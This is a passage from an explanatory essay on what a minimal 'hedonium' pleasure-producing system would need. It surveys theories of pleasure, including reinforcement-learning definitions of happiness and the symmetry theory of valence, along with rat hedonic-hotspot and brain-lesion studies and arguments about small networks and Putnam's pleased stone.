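### Judging something good, or demanding more of it

Henry Sidgwick defined pleasure as a feeling that an intelligent being at least implicitly apprehends as desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes related views on which pleasure is partly a feeling that something is good, or has goodness as its object whether or not goodness exists. On these *evaluative* theories, the core is an experience and some way of representing it as good.

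The main objection is that this requires too much of the subject. A newborn baby seems to enjoy milk, but it's doubtful that a newborn can apprehend anything as desirable. The natural reply is that Sidgwick requires only that the subject apprehend it "implicitly", and a baby might register the milk as good without having a concept of goodness. But the weaker this requirement is, the harder it is to distinguish apprehending the milk as desirable from simply wanting it.

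*Imperative* theories replace the judgment with a command. The content of Anna's pleasure is roughly "more of this", and that of a toothache is "less of this". A system doesn't need to represent anything as good to issue a command, so this core looks smaller. But a command usually guides some action, and a block of hedonium that can't act would contain commands that nothing could carry out.

A defender could point out that a paralyzed patient's thirst still urges her to drink, but she has plans and a motor system that the thirst would drive if the paralysis lifted. The engineer has deliberately left these out of the block. An imperative theorist has to say whether an instruction is still an instruction when nothing was ever there to follow it. If it isn't, hedonium must include some machinery for choosing or acting, even if that machinery does nothing useful.

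### Happiness as things going better than expected

Formal definitions give the engineer something to calculate. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, consider agents that learn which actions to take from numerical rewards. They leave aside whether such agents experience anything. They treat pleasure as the reward itself, and define happiness differently:

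happiness = r + γV̂(h′) − V̂(h)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received. V̂(h) is its earlier estimate of the total reward to come, and V̂(h′) is its estimate now. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In simple environments, the whole expression is the *temporal difference error*, which many learning programs use to correct their estimates.

Daswani and Leike split happiness into a "payout", which is how far the reward exceeded expectations, and "good news", which is how far the outlook improved. In their example, Mary gets a free drink on a budget flight, then hears that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall.

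A good reason not to equate happiness with reward is that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which actions are best, or by how much, yet it would make the agent happier. The constant could be any size, so a hedonist who took reward to be what matters could make hedonium by writing a very large number into a register.

"A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents" proves that, under its own definition, an agent that knows its environment has an expected happiness of zero, because pleasant and unpleasant surprises cancel out. Lasting happiness, on that definition, requires the agent to keep underestimating what it will get.

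Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, γ is 0.5, and the agent starts out expecting nothing. Its happiness at the first step is 1. If it corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error each time, its happiness falls by 5% per step and adds up to only 20 over an unlimited life. If it never corrects its estimate, its happiness stays at 1 forever. Daswani and Leike notice the same effect in one of their examples. By this formula, the best hedonium would be an agent that expects too little and can't learn, so that the same reward always exceeds its expectations.

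The engineer also needs to know how much happiness each design yields. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes an agent's happiness 1,000 times as large once its estimates have adjusted, although it behaves exactly as before. Daswani and Leike accept that the exact number can't be used to compare two agents. The number's sign shows whether an agent is happy or unhappy, but calculating happiness per joule requires more than the sign.

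### What people's happiness ratings follow

To see how well the definition matches human happiness, Daswani and Leike used data from a 2014 study by Robb Rutledge and colleagues, in which 18,420 people played a gambling game on their phones. In each of 30 rounds, players chose between a sure amount and a gamble, and every two or three rounds they rated how happy they were at that moment.

Later studies still use Rutledge's model. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* gives it as

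Happinessₜ = w₀ + w₁ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

where each sum covers every round j up to the current round t. CR is a sure reward that the player chose. EV is the average payoff of a gamble that the player chose, and RPE, the reward prediction error, is the outcome minus that average. If a gamble pays $10 or nothing with equal probability, its EV is $5, so winning gives an RPE of +5 and losing gives −5. The weights w₁ to w₃ show how strongly each kind of event affects mood, and w₀ is the player's baseline.

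In this equation, γ is a forgetting factor, so it discounts the past instead of the future. If γ is 0.5, a win three rounds ago counts for an eighth as much as a win now.

Daswani and Leike found that the predictions of Rutledge's model had an average correlation of 0.60 with players' ratings, compared with 0.56 for their own definition of happiness and 0.59 for a model that just added up rewards. They call the comparison inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, which made happiness on their definition hard to distinguish from reward.

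*Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) separated learning from reward by making the size of a reward unrelated to its probability. Happiness followed errors about the probability of winning, which were useful for learning the task, but not information irrelevant to learning. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* adds a term for gradual drift in mood, and the resulting model explained an average of 64% to 69% of the variation in ratings in three datasets and 47% in a clinical one. Prediction errors again had more weight than expected values.

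This is decent evidence that surprises affect how happy people say they are, but the equation doesn't define happiness. An engineer trying to make hedonium by maximizing the left-hand side could ignore the gambles and set w₀ to an enormous value. But w₀ is a number fitted to each person's ratings. It stands for everything about their mood that the game doesn't explain, including whatever makes them capable of happiness.

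### Feeling as the error that drives learning

Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, a paper from an AAAI symposium, defines valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is) as prediction error relative to a goal. Anything that learns has to work out whether an outcome brought it closer to its goals or took it further away. Berg claims that this calculation and the feeling are the same process, described from outside and from inside.

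A thermostat compares the temperature with a target but never changes its rule for switching on the heating, so Berg denies that it feels anything. On this view, a simple program that learns from rewards would have minimal experience. The core therefore includes a goal, some choice of actions, a comparison of the outcome with the goal, and a change in behavior based on that comparison.

The pessimistic agent that can't learn scores well on Daswani and Leike's formula but feels nothing on Berg's theory. Berg's hedonium has to keep learning, but successful learning eliminates the prediction errors that learning depends on. An engineer could maintain the supply of errors by wiping the device's memory so that it learns the same thing again, or by giving it an endless series of new tasks that go better than it expects.

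It isn't entirely clear what such a device should maximize. Berg says that an agent feels bad when it receives a large penalty that it expected. But the temporal difference error, Berg's first example of the relevant quantity, is zero when the agent fully expected the penalty. Valence must therefore include something else, presumably the agent's distance from its goal, and Berg gives no formula for it.

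The obvious objection is that a machine could calculate a signed error without feeling anything. Berg replies that scientists stopped treating heat and molecular motion as separate things that occur together because treating them as the same thing explained all the observations. Feeling and signed error likewise share a structure and a causal role, so Berg thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says they are different.

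One of Berg's own examples weakens this reply. When engineers train a neural network, the error signal for each adjustable number has a sign, which shows whether to raise or lower that number. If an engineer relabels one of these numbers so that high values become low ones, the sign of its error signal flips, although the network performs as well as before. So this kind of signed error doesn't have the same structure as good and bad feeling.

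Berg also has to deal with brain research that separates wanting from liking. He treats them as two kinds of evaluation, each with its own kind of feeling, and leaves open whether liking involves goals in his formal sense. If it doesn't, his definition omits the part of pleasure that most hedonists would want to multiply.

### The symmetry theory of valence

In *Principia Qualia*, Johnson (2016) looks for pleasure in the structure of an experience. He assumes that every experience has a mathematical object with exactly the same structure, so that each feature of the experience corresponds to a feature of the object. He also assumes that this object has something like a geometry, and that how good an experience feels is a real, measurable quantity.

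Pleasantness seems to be simple and to affect an experience as a whole, so Johnson looks for a mathematical property that is also simple and global. Drawing on hints from music, neuroscience and physics, he proposes symmetry, which a square has because it looks the same after a quarter turn. He hypothesizes that the more symmetrical the mathematical object that represents an experience, the more pleasant the experience.

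Under the symmetry theory of valence, hedonium would need an experience with the right symmetry, but no desires, goals, beliefs or learning. Gómez-Emilsson (2020), in *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*, expects the most blissful states to contain almost no information, so hedonium would be a smooth, almost featureless experience. He expects states close to pure noise to be neutral.

He also expects some of the worst experiences to be nearly as regular as the best ones, but with a few flaws in the pattern. If he is right, hedonium would be dangerous to manufacture, because a small defect could turn it into dolorium.

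Critics say that nobody has specified the mathematical object or explained how to measure its symmetry. Without both, no one can calculate how pleasant any experience is. Rough substitutes don't help much either. Johnson suggests that pleasant brain states should be more compressible (easier to describe briefly), but a pain that drives out every other thought would also seem to contain little information.

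Proponents reply that the symmetry theory is one piece of a future theory of consciousness. Once that theory supplies the object to be measured, they expect the right measure of symmetry to be obvious, with nothing left to adjust. They concede that their proposal depends on something that doesn't exist yet. Gómez-Emilsson would say that the all-consuming pain breaks up an otherwise regular pattern, but without a measure of symmetry, the main evidence for that break is the pain itself.

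Johnson predicts that gentle magnetic stimulation of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will feel much better at harmonically related frequencies such as 1, 2 and 4 Hz than at slightly mistuned ones such as 1.01, 2.01 and 3.98 Hz. He makes a similar prediction about electrical stimulation of the vagus nerve in time with music. Testing the theory this way assumes that symmetry in brain activity roughly matches symmetry in the unknown object, so a failed prediction could always be blamed on that assumption.

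Gómez-Emilsson cites recordings of brain activity during blissful meditation, which show a rhythm at 5.6 Hz and another at almost exactly twice that. He also proposes checking whether rhythms across the brain are in harmony during pleasant states. He says a positive result would validate the theory, but a negative one would not refute it, because symmetry might show up in some other way. A positive result should therefore persuade us less than he suggests.

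Trying to build hedonium by maximizing symmetry might also produce a system that experiences nothing. Johnson's work draws on integrated information theory, which assigns a system a number for how conscious it is, and he notes that this number drops very quickly if one tries to maximize symmetry.

### What hedonium would need under each theory

Rutledge's model is missing from this table because it predicts happiness ratings without defining pleasure. Daswani and Leike's row concerns what they call happiness.

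| Theory | Core | Faculties that cannot be removed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate feeling (Bentham, as Moen reads him) | The feeling of pleasure alone | Capacity for that one feeling |
| Hedonic tone (Moen) | Some experience with a pleasant tone | Capacity for at least one other kind of experience |
| Desire (Heathwood) | A sensation that its subject wants for its own sake while having it | Sensation, acquaintance with it, desire |
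| Attitude (Feldman) | Being pleased about some state of affairs | Representation, belief, the attitude of being pleased |
| Evaluative | An experience represented as good | Experience, at least implicit evaluation |
| Imperative | A command for more of something | Whatever makes a signal count as a command, possibly including choice or action |
| Better than expected (Daswani and Leike) | Reward and outlook that exceed an earlier estimate | Reward signal, estimate of future reward |
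| Error that drives learning (Berg) | Progress toward a goal, used to change behavior | Goals, choice of actions, evaluation, learning |
| Symmetry (Johnson) | An experience with a highly symmetrical structure | Consciousness |

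## What brain experiments show about the smallest basis of pleasure

An engineer who can't choose between these theories could start from brains instead, because brains are the only things that anyone is sure can produce pleasure. The engineer would try to find the smallest piece of brain that can produce pleasure on its own, then copy it.

Neuroscientists look for something close to that piece. In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, the philosopher Chalmers (2000) defines a neural correlate of a conscious state as a minimal neural system whose activity is sufficient, under certain background conditions, for that state. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of the system would be sufficient by itself. Anna's whole brain is too large to be the correlate of her enjoying her soup, because she could presumably still enjoy it without the brain cells that move her left foot.

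Whether activity in a brain region is sufficient for an experience depends on the background conditions. Chalmers proposes a normally functioning brain, perhaps with unusual stimuli or limited electrical stimulation, but without damage. He needs a condition like this because the correlates that researchers propose are usually fairly small. One candidate for visual experience is the inferior temporal cortex, and almost nobody believes that this region would still produce visual experience if a surgeon removed it and kept it active outside the brain.

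Chalmers therefore separates a *core* correlate from a *total* one, adapting a distinction by the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. The total correlate includes every physical process that the experience requires. The core correlate is the part whose changes correspond to changes in the experience while the rest of the brain works normally. This core is a part of the brain, unlike the core of pleasure in the theories above. It is like a faucet, which controls how much water comes out when it is connected to a water supply but produces no water on its own.

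Hedonium would need a total correlate or something else that serves the same function. Chalmers expects a total correlate to be far larger than the correlates in current hypotheses, perhaps a pared-down set of processes from several regions of the brain. A small piece might not produce experience by itself because it supports experience only through its effects on surrounding systems, such as making information available to many of them.

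### How to tell whether a rat likes sugar

Most experiments on what causes pleasure use rats, which can't describe their feelings. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) uses "liking" in quotation marks for reactions that an observer can measure, and the word without quotation marks for the conscious feeling.

The standard test for "liking" comes from Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren. As Grill (2014) recalls in *Ingestive Classics*, they ran a tube into the front of a rat's mouth, delivered tiny amounts of liquid, and went through the video frame by frame. Sugar makes a rat lick rhythmically and swallow, while bitter quinine triggers a different series of movements that expel the liquid. Newborn babies and apes make similar faces at the same tastes.

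The test measures more than a rat's willingness to eat. In an experiment that Grill describes, three groups of rats tasted a new sugar and then received an injection that made them feel sick, a shock to the feet, or a dose of lactose that they could not absorb properly. All three groups later avoided the sugar about equally. But only the rats that had felt sick reacted to it as if it were bitter, while the others still licked when the sugar reached their mouths. Similarly, nausea can make a food taste bad to people, whereas cramps make them eat less of a food that they still call tasty.

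This parallel is a decent reason to think that, if rats have feelings at all, their licking depends on how good the sugar tastes to them. But it doesn't show that each lick comes with a feeling. Berridge and Kringelbach cite experiments in which very brief or mild stimuli caused "liking" reactions that changed people's behavior without any conscious pleasure.

### Hotspots of about a cubic millimeter

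Peciña and Berridge (2005), in *Hedonic Hot Spot in Nucleus Accumbens Shell*, tested where in the brain an opioid makes rats "like" sugar more. They injected the opioid DAMGO, which stimulates mu-opioid receptors, at many sites in the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain. The injections increased "liking" in only one quadrant of the medial shell.

Summaries of the experiment disagree about how much the drug increased positive reactions. NIDA's *Scientists Pinpoint Brain's Sweet Tooth* (2007) reports two to four times as many as in other parts of the shell. A review, *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, reports a threefold increase, and Berridge and Kringelbach write "at least double". The review also reports that rats ate two to eight times as much as usual wherever in the shell they received the drug,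 including places toward the back where it made sugar *less* "liked".

Berridge and Kringelbach call a region like that quadrant a hedonic hotspot. Each hotspot on their map of the rat brain is about 1 cubic millimeter, and the one in the nucleus accumbens takes up about a tenth of that structure. Another is in the ventral pallidum, a major target of signals from the accumbens, and a third is in the brainstem. Later work added two in the cortex. If hotspots grow in proportion to the brain, a human one would be about a cubic centimeter.

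The hotspot experiments give several reasons to doubt that a hotspot is enough for pleasure by itself. If it were, neuroscientists would already have found something like a unit of hedonium, and an engineer could fit more than a thousand hotspots into the volume of one human brain, roughly 1,300 cubic centimeters.

*Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026) is one of the newest studies. Murata and Berridge injected 13 rats in the inner front part of the olfactory tubercle, an area next to the accumbens that receives signals about smell, and 12 in the outer front part. On different days, each rat received one of three drugs or a drug-free fluid, and 25 minutes later it got weak sugar water through a tube for one minute. The table gives the average number of reactions as a percentage of the number after the drug-free fluid.

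| Drug | "Liking", inner part | "Disgust", inner part | "Liking", outer part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMGO | 173% | 36% | 61% |
| Orexin-A | 183% | 49% | No significant change |
| Muscimol | 198% | No significant change | No significant change |

None of the drugs made the rats lick before the sugar arrived. The hotspot therefore seems to control how strong a reaction is once something else has triggered it.

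However, a rat might feel good without licking. In *Opioid Hedonic Hotspot in Nucleus Accumbens Shell*, Castro and Berridge (2014) injected the accumbens hotspot with drugs that act on three kinds of opioid receptor, and found that each kind made rats prefer the place where they received the injection. So the drugs may have some rewarding effect without sugar, although a rat can return to a place for reasons other than having enjoyed it.

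The muscimol result complicates any plan to copy a hotspot. Muscimol imitates GABA, a chemical that brain cells use to inhibit each other, so it quiets the cells it reaches. Murata and Berridge think it may work by stopping cells in the hotspot from inhibiting cells elsewhere. If so, an engineer who copied the hotspot in its most effective state would be mass-producing quieted cells without the cells they normally inhibit.

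Hotspots also depend on each other. When experimenters block opioid signals in either the accumbens or the ventral pallidum hotspot, stimulating the other no longer increases "liking". Murata and Berridge looked for a wider network by counting cells that contained Fos, a protein that marks recent activity, in 12 more rats. DAMGO in the new hotspot seemed to raise the count in two previously known ones, but neither increase was statistically significant after they corrected for having tested 22 regions.

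Stimulating the accumbens hotspot can increase a rat's "liking" of sugar, but destroying it doesn't reduce normal "liking", so the hotspot isn't necessary for the reaction. Destroying the ventral pallidum hotspot does reduce "liking", and the rat then gapes and shakes its head at sugar as if it were bitter. Of all the hotspots, the one in the ventral pallidum is the strongest candidate for part of the total correlate, at least for the pleasure of taste.

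Even the rat's surroundings can change what a piece of brain tissue does. Berridge and Kringelbach describe injections of another drug, DNQX, along the accumbens shell. At some sites, the same injection made rats eager to eat in a quiet, familiar setting but fearful under bright lights and loud rock music. These reactions are appetite and fear, not "liking", but they are a warning to anyone who wants to manufacture a piece of brain and supply the background later, because the background can determine whether the effect is attractive or frightening.

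All of this evidence is about behavior, and it supports conclusions about felt pleasure only if licking and pleasure go together. Berridge also co-authored every study that he and Kringelbach cite for the existence of the hotspots, so more confirmation from other laboratories would help.

### Rats without a working forebrain

Experimenters can also remove a large brain region, rather than stimulate a small one, and see which behaviors remain. *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats* (Grill and Norgren, 1978) describes simple behavioral tests of 12 intact rats and two surgically altered groups of 10. The decerebrate rats had no communication between the forebrain and the hindbrain. The thalamic rats kept the thalamus, a structure near the middle of the brain, but had lost everything above and in front of it.

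The thalamic rats were less impaired than the decerebrate rats by most measures. They climbed and explored objects much as intact rats did, whereas the decerebrate rats did nothing spontaneously except groom. But the decerebrate rats reacted to taste almost exactly as intact rats did, licking at sugar and rejecting quinine, while the thalamic rats rejected everything, including sugar.

So the positive reaction disappeared after one operation but survived a more drastic one. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that removing the upper forebrain releases circuits around the thalamus and hypothalamus that produce disgust, and that the lower cut disables those circuits too. In the stripping step, an engineer who removes parts one at a time and stops when pleasure seems to disappear could therefore miss a smaller system that still has it.

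In *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, Grill and Norgren report that hungry decerebrate rats swallowed a taste they had rejected when full, so their response was more than a fixed reflex. Intact rats easily learn to reject a taste that came before an illness, but the decerebrate rats did not.

Grill concludes that the hindbrain is enough to produce the mouth movements, which would be true whether or not the hindbrain feels anything. The human evidence is also about behavior rather than feeling. In 1973, J. E. Steiner described how the faces of newborns react to tastes, both in normal newborns and in those with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the forebrain never develops. Berridge and Kringelbach cite Steiner's work as evidence that the basic circuitry for these expressions is in the brainstem.

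### What remains after human brain damage

Some children with hydranencephaly, who have almost no cortex, react in ways that are harder to dismiss as evidence of pleasure than licking is. Berridge and Kringelbach quote a description of a six-year-old boy who had no cerebral tissue in front of his thalamus except small remnants of the temporal lobes. He smiled when people spoke to him and giggled when they played with him. He reacted more strongly to people than to his favorite toys and music, and in a different way. It is hard to believe that he felt nothing, but he could not tell anyone what he felt, so this evidence also comes from behavior.

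Studies of people give more direct evidence about felt pleasure, because people can say what they feel. In brain scans, activity in one part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, follows people's ratings of pleasantness especially closely. After someone eats a large helping of a food, they find it less pleasant and the activity falls. The taste hasn't changed, so the activity can't just be a response to sweetness. The same region also responds to music, drugs and orgasm. However, these results show only that the activity and the feeling occur together.

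The experiments also don't show that pleasure requires the orbitofrontal cortex. Berridge and Kringelbach describe a patient who had lost this region and several other areas linked to emotion, including the amygdala, but still told researchers, "I have a strong feeling of happiness". Thousands of people had lobotomies in the 1950s that removed or disconnected most of the prefrontal lobe, yet they appeared to keep most of their capacity for pleasure.

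Chalmers argues that damage can change how a brain is organized, so a region might be a correlate of pleasure in healthy people even if an injured brain manages without it. This is a good reason not to rule out the orbitofrontal cortex as a correlate in normal brains. It matters less for building hedonium, which requires only some system that is sufficient for pleasure. If the patient's report was accurate, the remaining brain tissue was sufficient, and hedonium can do without the missing parts. Unfortunately, the patient still had most of a brain, including everything needed to hold a conversation.

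### Working for a reward without enjoying it

For a long time, the most famous evidence about pleasure in the brain came from animals that stimulated their own brains. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work to turn on an electrode in certain brain areas. Hungry rats often ignored food to do it. Olds soon called these sites "pleasure centers". If activating them were enough to produce pleasure, hedonium might need little more than the right cells and a current.

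Berridge and Kringelbach think most of these electrodes produced "wanting", a pull toward something that can be strong without being pleasant or even conscious. In a 1991 experiment, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, one of the classic sites. The rats ate at least four times as much as usual, but they did not lick more at sugar. If anything, they gaped at it. This rules out the idea that the current made food taste better, but the current may still have felt good in itself, and experiments on rats can't settle whether it did.

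The psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes in the brains of psychiatric patients, who also pressed the button eagerly. His best-known case is a young man called B-19, whose operation was partly an attempt to change his sexual orientation. Heath wrote that stimulation gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. Berridge and Kringelbach object that Heath never quotes him as saying it felt good, and that the stimulation made him want sex rather than serving as a substitute for it. The missing quotation is weak evidence against pleasure, since Heath may not have written down what B-19 said, but Heath's summary isn't strong evidence for pleasure either.

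A 2008 study of later patients, cited by Berridge and Kringelbach, is more informative. These patients received electrodes in the nucleus accumbens as a treatment for depression, and they usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. One man noticed no change in himself but remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen its cathedral. He went the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again. The researchers explicitly reported no "liking" during stimulation. The study bears directly on felt pleasure because these patients could have said that the stimulation felt good.

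Research on dopamine, a chemical that many of these electrodes cause the brain to release, supports the same conclusion. Rats with only about 1% of their normal dopamine still lick at sugar as usual. This evidence is again behavioral, but people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, also rate sweet tastes as pleasant as other people do, and drugs that raise dopamine don't raise such ratings. Roy Wise, who proposed that dopamine produces pleasure, later gave up the idea.

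The evidence doesn't rule out that an electrode can cause pleasure, as Berridge and Kringelbach acknowledge, and they accept that some electrodes relieve pain or distress. They also have to explain why cocaine, which raises dopamine, feels so good. They suggest that it also activates the brain's own opioids, or that people mistake intense "wanting" for pleasure. The second explanation would weaken their method, because if people can be wrong about whether they feel pleasure, their ratings are a less reliable guide to it in other cases too.

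Still, because "wanting" can occur without "liking", an engineer can't rely on the simplest test for pleasure, which is how hard a device works to keep itself switched on. A device that works as hard as possible may feel no pleasure at all. It might even be miserable, since Berridge and Kringelbach point out that "wanting" can turn into frustration, as it did for Tantalus, whom the gods kept hungry with food just out of reach. This doesn't refute Heathwood's desire theory, since a bare pull toward a button is not a desire for a present sensation. But an engineer following his theory would have to check whether the device had such a desire or only the pull.

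### Living tissue that cannot report

Among things that can't report or choose anything, the nearest real counterpart to hedonium would be an "island of awareness", a living piece of brain that has experiences although it is cut off from the senses and the muscles. Surgeons have been disconnecting parts of brains for decades, but it is hard to find out whether any of that tissue is aware.

In a decerebrate rat, the hindbrain still controls the mouth, which is why Grill and Norgren could test it. Even if the forebrain also stays alive, the cut has disconnected it from the tongue, so the taste test can't detect anything that happens in the forebrain. Yet the forebrain contains most of the known hotspots and, on many views, is more likely than the hindbrain to feel something.

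Lobotomy raises the same problem in people. When a surgeon disconnected part of a patient's frontal lobe and left it in place, the patient's later statements came from the rest of the brain, so they are evidence only about what the rest of the brain felt.

Chalmers's jar example suggests that tissue like this probably has no experience, because it has lost the background it normally works in. But this intuition is about small regions, and it weakens as the piece gets larger. Few people would be as confident that a whole forebrain has no experience as they are about a cubic centimeter of temporal cortex. How much of the background can be removed without ending experience, and whether something simpler could replace it, depends partly on which features of the process matter.

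An experimenter could keep a ventral pallidum alive in a dish, add DAMGO, and record its cells responding as they do in a rat that is licking sugar. But to conclude that the tissue feels pleasure, she would need a principle for recognizing experience without a facial expression or verbal report. Chalmers points out that experiments can't supply the most basic principles of this kind, because interpreting the results already requires them.

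## How far a pleasure process can be simplified

A block of hedonium couldn't report what it felt, so deciding which parts of a pleasure process are dispensable requires a theory of consciousness. Bostrom's machine saves resources in four ways: it omits mental faculties, looks up answers instead of computing them, simulates minds coarsely, and lets many minds share machinery. All of this assumes that a digital process can feel pleasure if it performs the right computation, a view called computational functionalism. Its supporters disagree about which computation that is and how much of it has to take place.

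### Leaving out memory, perception and language

Bostrom suggests that a machine built to produce pleasure might do without memory, perception, language and executive function (planning and the control of attention). People who lose their speech after a stroke, or who can't form new memories, still seem to enjoy a meal. But each of them has lost only one of these faculties, so their cases don't show that pleasure would survive the loss of all four.

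Long-term memory looks easiest to remove. A commenter on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog described someone close to them who had a massive heart attack and later remembered nothing of the previous two weeks, including his best friend's wedding. Few people would conclude that he felt nothing at the wedding. But he could presumably remember the start of a toast when he heard the end of it, and this short-term memory is harder to do without. *Consciousness & the small network argument* (Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner, 2007) cites evidence that people become conscious of a stimulus only after several hundred milliseconds. A single neuron can't hold a signal that long, so connected neurons have to keep it going.

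Theories of consciousness disagree about which other parts the machine could omit. Victor Lamme emphasizes recurrent processing, in which signals from later stages return to earlier ones. That doesn't obviously require language, planning or working eyes. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë think perception happens in a loop of sensing and acting, and becomes conscious when it involves attention and planning. A driver on a familiar road, for example, may notice a traffic sign only when she has to choose a route. If O'Regan and Noë are right, the machine needs both perception and executive function. On David Rosenthal's theory, a conscious system has to represent its own mental states, so the machine would need some self-monitoring.

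The engineer also has to keep whatever pleasure itself requires. A mind that never learns might be conscious under Lamme's theory, but it would not feel pleasure under Berg's account of valence.

### How few neurons the theories require

An engineer who adopts one of these theories can keep removing parts from a system as long as it still meets the theory's criterion. Herzog and colleagues did this as a thought experiment and found that very small networks meet the criteria of many theories.

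| Proposed basis of consciousness | Small network that has it |
|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Two neurons connected to each other |
| Synchronized firing | Three interconnected neurons |
| A loop of perception and action | Two neurons working as a thermostat, one for the sensor and one for the heater switch |
| Competition between neurons that settles into a stable, resonant state | Seven neurons: three competitors, three inputs and one that controls vigilance |
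| A tightly connected cluster with many internal states | Nine neurons in three groups |

The nine-neuron network is a response to the suggestion that consciousness requires complexity. Each neuron has 2ᵖ possible states, described by p bits. The three neurons in a group agree on the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds and on the second in 50, with the time halving for each further bit, so the total is always less than 200 milliseconds. With ten bits, each neuron has 1,024 possible states, and the network scores high on a measure of complexity that Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998.

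Herzog and colleagues considered what a theorist might add to a theory of consciousness to exclude very small networks. Attention requires only one more input from another small group of neurons. Cognition doesn't help, since a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people do, presumably without experiencing anything. Size doesn't help either, because it's hard to see why ten billion neurons in a row would be conscious if three aren't.

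Herzog and colleagues conclude that recurrence, complexity and the other proposed features may be necessary for consciousness, but that something is still missing. This relies on the intuition that tiny networks feel nothing. Some theorists, including Lamme, reject that intuition and would grant such networks an almost vanishing amount of consciousness. Herzog and colleagues reply that it then becomes unclear how to count minds. If someone connects two conscious three-neuron systems, the result might be one mind, the original two, or several new ones made of overlapping groups.

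If feeling requires an ingredient that a theory leaves out, a machine that makes hedonium from that theory will omit the ingredient and produce pairs of neurons that feel nothing. Even if the pairs do feel something, the machine's builder still needs a reason to think that the feeling is pleasure.

Researchers often build miniature networks without claiming to have built minds. *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2005) used a highly simplified "minimal network" to study why people can fail to notice conspicuous but irrelevant things. A network can model that failure well without experiencing anything, but hedonium has to actually feel pleasure.

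### A stone that is pleased

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, if computation were enough for a mind, a mind would need much less than two neurons. He used finite-state automata, which are lists of states with a rule for which state comes next. For example, an automaton could alternate between two states, "pleased" and "not pleased".

Now take a stone between 12:00 and 12:07. Changing light and gravity affect it all the time, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Call the physical states it passes through in the first minute s₁, those in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. Then define:

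pleased = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

not pleased = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

The stone now goes through the automaton's states in the right order. If that is enough to realize an automaton, and if pleasure consists in realizing this one, the stone feels pleasure for four minutes out of seven. The same method works for any automaton that receives no input.

These groupings look artificial, but Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and artificial states that would solve the problem. He objects instead that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened to the stone on one occasion. A system implements an automaton only if it *would* make the right transition whenever it was in a given state. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the stone would have entered some other physical state, and Putnam's mapping doesn't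 specify which state of the automaton that would correspond to. The mapping also leaves out any states of the automaton that didn't occur.

Chalmers then shows that a clock and a dial are enough to meet this objection. A clock is a part of the system that reliably moves through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable. If the actual run never reaches some of the automaton's states, the mapping assigns them to states the system would have gone through with the dial at another setting. Every system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers thinks most physical systems contain both, and he suggests marks on rocks as dials.

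He concludes that automata of this kind are too simple to describe minds. He proposes instead the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state has many parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every possible combination of the parts' values. Thirty two-valued parts have 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and there is practically no chance that a stone would follow the rules for all of them. The philosopher Shagrir says this result limits Putnam's proof to relatively simple automata.

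A hedonium engineer is looking for a simple process. The simplest automaton for bliss might have one part with two states, "pleased" and "not pleased", and a rule that each state leads to itself. A scratch on a stone implements this automaton, because a scratched stone stays scratched and an unscratched one would stay unscratched. Chalmers's condition stops a stone from having a human mind, but it doesn't stop a scratch from implementing two-state bliss. To exclude the scratch, we have to require more structure for pleasure, and the engineer then has to build that structure into every copy.

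Another problem is that the scratched stone implements permanent displeasure just as well, because the rule stays the same if we exchange the labels. Richer systems may have the same problem. In later work on Chalmers's theory, Shagrir argues that one system may implement several automata at once and so, if computation is enough for a mind, have several minds. Hedonium might then also be dolorium.

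Some philosophers doubt that what a system *would* have done can affect what it feels. In an argument by Tim Maudlin that Chalmers mentions, someone blocks a connection that is idle and would matter only if circumstances were different. Nothing that actually happens in the system changes, so it seems odd that its experience should change or vanish. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, namely that over a limited period every open system goes through the same series of states as an automaton running a particular program.

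If Maudlin is right, an engineer can remove every connection that is inactive during a pleasant moment without losing the pleasure. That leaves only a single series of states, which, by Bishop's argument, a stone has too. A functionalist who denies that stones feel pleasure therefore has to keep the inactive connections, though an engineer maximizing pleasure per joule would remove them first.

### Stored answers in place of computation

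Lookup tables can be harmless or drastic, depending on how much each one replaces. For a simulated neuron with ten inputs, each on or off, a table of responses has 2¹⁰ rows, or 1,024. Replacing every neuron's arithmetic with such a table still leaves the neurons as separate parts that affect each other, so the system can still pass Chalmers's test.

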